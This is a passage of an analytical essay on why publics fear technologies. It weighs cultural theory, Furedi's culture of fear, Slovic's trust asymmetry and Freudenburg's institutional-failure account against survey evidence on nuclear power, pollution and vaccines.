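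The book grew partly out of Wildavsky's curiosity about why people had suddenly turned against nuclear power, a technology they used to celebrate. Stoltz (2014), in *Diagram of Theory*, dates the collaboration to 1977, when Wildavsky became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, an American institute for social research.

### Dangers that hold a group together

Douglas had studied ideas of pollution in many cultures. A 1982 review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as the dangers to worry about. The Hima, who herd cattle in Uganda, believed that anyone who ate vegetables and then drank milk would harm the cows, so they had to fast for 12 hours between the two. The rule kept the Hima apart from the farmers who lived among them and gave them a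 reason not to let farmers own cattle, though it did nothing for the cows.

Douglas and Wildavsky thought that American campaigns against pollution worked in a similar way. They divided society into a centre of powerful institutions and a border where protest groups form. Members of a protest group can leave at any time, and a group that treats everyone as equal has no leader who can order them to stay. Such a group can hold together through a shared belief that its members are good and that the corrupt world outside is about to cause a catastrophe. Warnings of irreversible pollution by big business fit this belief well.

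One of their examples was the Sierra Club, an old conservation society that grew quickly under an energetic leader. Its long-standing members feared losing the club they knew and outvoted him. He left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and fought pollution, while the Sierra Club continued its hikes and its defence of the wilderness.

Wildavsky was blunter in Phillips's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*. He imagined a shopkeeper who spreads a rumour that his rival's sour cream causes cancer, and said egalitarians were doing the same to corporations. He also said that in his youth risk "went along with the job", but that people increasingly described it as something outsiders imposed on them. He thought that calling a risk involuntary was already a way of rejecting it.

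Wildavsky's point is a useful warning about Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks, because people can reclassify a danger from one to the other. Lemuel Shaw ruled in 1842 that a railway engineer had accepted the ordinary dangers of his job. Someone who thinks the engineer had no real choice would call the same dangers imposed. But the new label may be the correct one, and Wildavsky's point gives no way to tell which is right.

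If the theory is correct, alarm about technology should have grown along with egalitarian movements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says Wildavsky thought these movements gained strength after the Vietnam War radicalised a generation of intellectuals. The timing roughly fits, as the *New York Review* dates widespread agitation over the environment to about 1965, when pollution was often less severe than before. But incomes, television and new laws were changing in the same years, and they could explain the timing equally well.

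The theory does less well at explaining differences between countries. According to a review quoted in Contemporary Thinkers' *Risk and Culture*, the book set out to explain a concern about pollution that had arisen throughout the West but "with particular force in the United States". If something lasting in American culture had caused this stronger concern, American rules should have stayed stricter than European ones. Hammitt, Wiener and their colleagues found the two about equally strict from 1970 to 2004, with a slight shift towards stricter rules in Europe. The theory also has trouble explaining how widespread opposition became. By 1986 a large majority of Americans opposed a reactor near their home, and few of them can have belonged to a protest group.

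The *New York Review* also objected that some pollution is real. Vegetables in a person's stomach don't make cows sick, but many industrial pollutants do make people sick. Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from a liquefied natural gas plant on an island in the Thames. The neighbours' worries hardly needed a theory of culture to explain them. A 1978 British government report put the chance of a single accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand a year, or about 3 percent over 30 years.

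### Four worldviews

Later versions of the theory sort people by two features of their social lives. "Group" is how strongly they belong to a bounded community, and "grid" is how much rules and rank restrict what they may do. Combining the two gives four worldviews.

| Worldview | Group | Grid | View of nature | Dangers that should worry them most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Strong | Strong | Forgiving, up to a limit | Crime and other threats to social order |
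| Egalitarian | Strong | Weak | Fragile | Irreversible damage, especially by powerful institutions |
| Individualist | Weak | Weak | Robust | Interference with trade and personal choice |
| Fatalist | Weak | Strong | Unpredictable | No clear prediction |

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, wrote a set of statements to measure these worldviews, such as the claim that a fairer distribution of wealth would reduce conflict. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, gave an adapted version to 131 residents of Norwich, England. The residents also rated 13 risks, including nuclear power, mugging and food colouring, on five questions, such as how many people each one killed and how acceptable it was.

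The strongest correlation between a worldview and a rating was 0.34, so worldview accounted for at most about 12 percent (0.34 squared) of the differences between people's ratings. The nine risk characteristics that psychologists use, such as dread and delayed harm, together accounted for as much as 50 percent.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to cultural theory because, as Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) noted in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, worldviews are further in meaning from the risk ratings than risk characteristics such as dread are. Saying that you dread nuclear power is close to saying that you think it risky. The belief that wealth should be shared more equally isn't about nuclear power at all, so even a weak link between that belief and the ratings is interesting.

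Of 260 correlations, 77 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. Of the theory's 25 predictions, 18 came true. The test was generous, because a prediction counted as correct if it held on any of the five questions, but probably only about three would have passed by chance. Egalitarians worried more about nuclear power, and hierarchists worried more about mugging and terrorism. Egalitarians also rated driving as more harmful than the theory had predicted, apparently because they were thinking of exhaust fumes and new roads while individualists were thinking of crashes.

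The four types describe actual people poorly. Only 14 percent of the Norwich residents scored above the midpoint on just one worldview. Most agreed with statements from several, so a person could want both more equality and more discipline.

A larger French survey found even weaker links between worldviews and perceived risk. In *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (1998), Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris reported that worldviews accounted for at most about 6 percent of the differences in how 1,022 people rated 20 risks. Egalitarianism had the most consistent effect, and more egalitarian people were more concerned about every industrial hazard on the list. The researchers noted that worldviews predict people's policy preferences better than their judgments of danger. That makes sense if cultural theory is mainly about politics.

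The Yale law professor Dan Kahan attributed much of the trouble to the measurements. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he pointed out that Dake's method can score the same person as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory can't predict what that person will fear. Kahan instead used two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community, which together give each person a single position.

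Kahan's group used these scales in a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. Among people who received no information, worldview made little difference to whether they thought its benefits outweighed its risks. When others read a short, balanced account of both, those who favoured hierarchy and individualism became more positive, and those who favoured equality and community became more negative. So the same facts can increase disagreement, which helps explain why better information often fails to end a dispute.

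None of these surveys followed a population over decades, so they can't show whether egalitarian views spread as tolerance fell. According to Marris and her colleagues, Douglas tended to think that people keep the same worldview throughout their lives. If so, worldviews can't easily explain why support for nuclear power fell until 2016 and then recovered in both parties. A defender of the theory could plausibly say that egalitarians had come to fear climate change more than reactors, but this does little to support the theory, which could have explained the opposite result equally well.

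### A general culture of fear

In *Culture of Fear* (2002), the British sociologist Frank Furedi argued that the change went far beyond politics. He thought Western societies had developed a free-floating anxiety that attached itself to one thing after another, including genetically modified crops, strangers and shaking hands. Douglas and Wildavsky expected different groups to fear different things, but Furedi thought nearly everyone had become more fearful of nearly everything, although people in the West had never been safer. He also thought the word "risk" had lost its positive side, so people no longer spoke of a good risk.

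His best-known evidence is a count of the phrase "at risk" in British newspapers, which rose from 2,037 uses in 1994 to 18,003 in 2000. But he counted total uses, not uses per million words, and searchable newspaper archives grew quickly in the 1990s. He also found that uses of "plague" rose from 45 in 1990 to 2,298 in 2000. Coverage of plagues is unlikely to have grown 51-fold, so much of both increases probably came from the growth of the archives. Fashions in language may account for some of the rest.

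The decline in children's freedom is stronger evidence. Furedi quotes a study which found that 80 percent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9 percent did in 1990. Traffic was the reason parents mentioned most often, so the change concerns a technological risk. But British traffic roughly doubled over the same period, and more families had a car for the school run, so parents might have stopped letting their children go alone even if they were as tolerant of danger as their own parents had been.

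If Furedi is right, worry should rise for most technologies at once and keep rising. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study and found no general rise, though they used a different kind of sample. American support for nuclear power also recovered in the decades when, according to Furedi, fear was spreading. He lists mobile phones among the scares of early 2001, yet most British households had a mobile phone within about a year.

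The Competitive Enterprise Institute agrees with Furedi that people fear technology too much. But it points out that the generation that called for stricter regulation also took up hang-gliding, adventurous travel and illegal drugs, which is a good objection to any theory that people have become afraid of danger in general.

Furedi was also too quick to dismiss some warnings. He treated the idea that long flights cause blood clots as speculation, but in 2007 a World Health Organization project concluded that journeys of more than four hours roughly double the risk. The scare had still been out of proportion, because the doubled risk was only about 1 in 6,000.

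### Trust that is easier to lose than to gain

People who can't check a danger for themselves have to decide whom to believe. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He had asked 103 students how much each of 45 imagined news events about a large nuclear plant near their home would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials falsifying safety records, had far more effect than good news. The good news that raised trust most was the creation of a board of local citizens with legal power to shut the plant.

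Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a definite event, while a year of safe operation is hard to notice. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable, and those who distrust an organisation avoid it and so never learn that it has improved. If a company lost three points of trust with each bad story and regained one with each good story, it would keep losing trust even with two good stories for every bad one.

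The students' reactions may partly reflect what they already thought of nuclear power. In a similar study of genetically modified food in Britain, published in 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people with firm views mostly interpreted news to fit those views. Bad news had more effect than good news on people in the middle. Slovic's finding therefore doesn't apply to everyone, but it still matters because the opinions of people in the middle often decide whether a technology has majority support.

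American trust in institutions fell. In the American National Election Studies, a series of university surveys that has tracked trust in government since 1958, the share of people who said they trust the government in Washington to do what is right "always" or "most of the time" fell from 76 percent in 1964 to 25 percent in 1980. In Gallup polls, the average share with high confidence in nine major institutions, including Congress, banks and newspapers, fell from 48 percent in 1979 to 28 percent in 2025. Science was an exception, with about 40 percent of Americans in the General Social Survey reporting a great deal of confidence in the scientific community from the 1970s to the 2010s.

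Opposition to technology rose as trust fell between the mid-1960s and 1980, as we would expect if falling trust made people less tolerant. Distrust may also explain why people who thought well of science opposed reactors, which utilities and government agencies ran and inspected. But the pattern did not hold after 1980. Trust in Washington recovered to 38 percent in 1986, the year Gallup recorded its highest opposition to local reactors. By the mid-2020s only about one American in five trusted the government, yet support for nuclear power was close to its record high.

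General distrust can also lower or raise tolerance for a technology. One person who thinks regulators are incompetent may oppose a reactor because they expect it to be poorly inspected, while another may want it built with fewer rules.

Trust in particular organisations probably matters more than trust in government as a whole. Students in Liu and colleagues' study rejected a self-driving car that was as safe as a taxi, mainly because they trusted it less. But the study compared two vehicles at one moment, so it can't show that trust in the makers of machines has declined. The nuclear polls also count against a strong version of Slovic's argument, because most of the support lost after Three Mile Island returned within five months.

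### When institutions fail

The sociologist William Freudenburg thought that much public distrust was deserved. In *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (1992), Freudenburg and Pastor complain that researchers kept asking why people rejected a technology but rarely asked why industry kept developing technologies that people rejected. Freudenburg used the word "recreancy" for the failure of experts or institutions to do their specialised jobs with the necessary vigour. An airline passenger depends on welders, inspectors and pilots she will never meet. If she reads that an inspector signed for checks he never made, she has good reason to worry even though nobody was hurt.

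Freudenburg and Pastor cite 19 cases of toxic waste contamination in which residents noticed the problem first and told officials about it. In 18 of them, the residents thought the officials' response was inadequate. These cases show that neighbours can be right before the experts are, but not how often, because places where people raised a false alarm would not appear in a list of contaminated sites.

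Freudenburg and Pastor also describe a cycle that begins when people trust a regulator and so stop paying attention to it. The companies it regulates keep asking for looser rules, the regulator relaxes, and an accident becomes more likely. After an accident, the regulator's critics gain credibility and it has to become stricter. It may also defend itself by calling the critics emotional and ignorant, which Freudenburg and Pastor think explains some of the official complaints about an irrational public.

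This explanation predicts that tolerance will fall after serious failures and return during long periods without them. The history of nuclear power fits that pattern better than it fits a steady decline in trust. The United States tightened its rules after 1979 and has had no reactor accident as serious since. Support eventually recovered, and by 2025 Congress and the president were pushing to speed up licensing. If Freudenburg and Pastor are right, people who favour reactors should be wary of faster licensing. But this is only one cycle for one technology, and the explanation doesn't account for why local opposition was rising well before Three Mile Island, or why national support was lowest in 2016, when there had been no particular failure.

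Freudenburg later tested the idea with a survey about a proposed nuclear waste site. Trust in the institutions responsible predicted people's attitudes much better than age, income, education or political values did. This link is stronger than the weak links found for worldviews, but it may overstate the effect of trust. Someone who opposes a waste site for another reason, such as its effect on house prices, is likely to tell an interviewer that they don't trust its managers either.

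### Is the public irrational?

Some criticisms of the public are strong. Wildavsky told Phillips that ordinary food contains about 10,000 times as much cancer-causing material from nature as from pesticides and other industrial residues. Someone who worries about cancer but considers only the residues ignores almost all of the danger. Wildavsky also argued that guarding against every imaginable harm uses up money that would otherwise make people healthier. But it may be sensible to concentrate on the residues, because a farmer can stop spraying a field more easily than remove a potato's natural poisons.

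Wildavsky thought that engineers and everyone else disagreed about nuclear power because they were all defending the institutions they preferred, not because of ignorance. He estimated that 95 percent of nuclear engineers and physicists thought nuclear power safe enough, that perhaps 60 percent of the public were very wary of it, and that almost every member of some campaign groups opposed it.

Ignorance is also a poor explanation for public opposition to nuclear power. Freudenburg and Pastor point out that Americans turned against reactors after a decades-long publicity campaign. Nearly five million people saw the Atomic Energy Commission's exhibitions and demonstrations in 1967 alone.

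Experts can be far too confident in their estimates. In 1975 a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the average American was more likely to die from a falling meteorite than from a nuclear power plant. The commission later withdrew its support for the report's summary. Researchers compared some of the report's detailed estimates with what had happened in working reactors. Each estimate had a range that was supposed to contain the actual value 90% of the time, but every actual value fell outside its range. The meteorite comparison could still be true, but people who doubted the report's precision were right.

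Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* says that familiarity makes experts complacent. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill named complacency among executives, engineers and officials as a major cause. The article also describes a classic study in which white men worried less about environmental health risks than white women or people of other races. The article suggests that people who worry more are also more likely to be harmed and less likely to have had a say in decisions about the risks.

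Brenot and her colleagues report that a small group of white men accounted for most of that difference. These men trusted institutions and did not want citizens to have more say in managing risks. Their lower concern was therefore linked to their political outlook, as well as to whatever they knew about the dangers. This doesn't prove that the worried majority judged the risks accurately. *Scientific American* cites women's more frequent seat belt use as evidence on who is more rational, but it shows greater caution, not necessarily greater accuracy.

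British parents who feared the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella around 2000 were wrong about the danger, but they had good reason to distrust the government. For years ministers had assured the public that beef from herds with BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably spread to people, and it has since killed 178 in Britain. In 1998 a doctor, Andrew Wakefield, suggested on the basis of 12 children that the vaccine might cause autism. A Finnish study of 1.8 million people found no link, and the government spent £3 million trying to reassure the public. Furedi quotes a mother who told the BBC, "after BSE, who can blame anybody for not believing the government".

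Her distrust was reasonable, but researchers in other countries had also checked the government's claims about the vaccine. By about 2001 the share of British children vaccinated had fallen to 85 percent, too low to prevent outbreaks. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.
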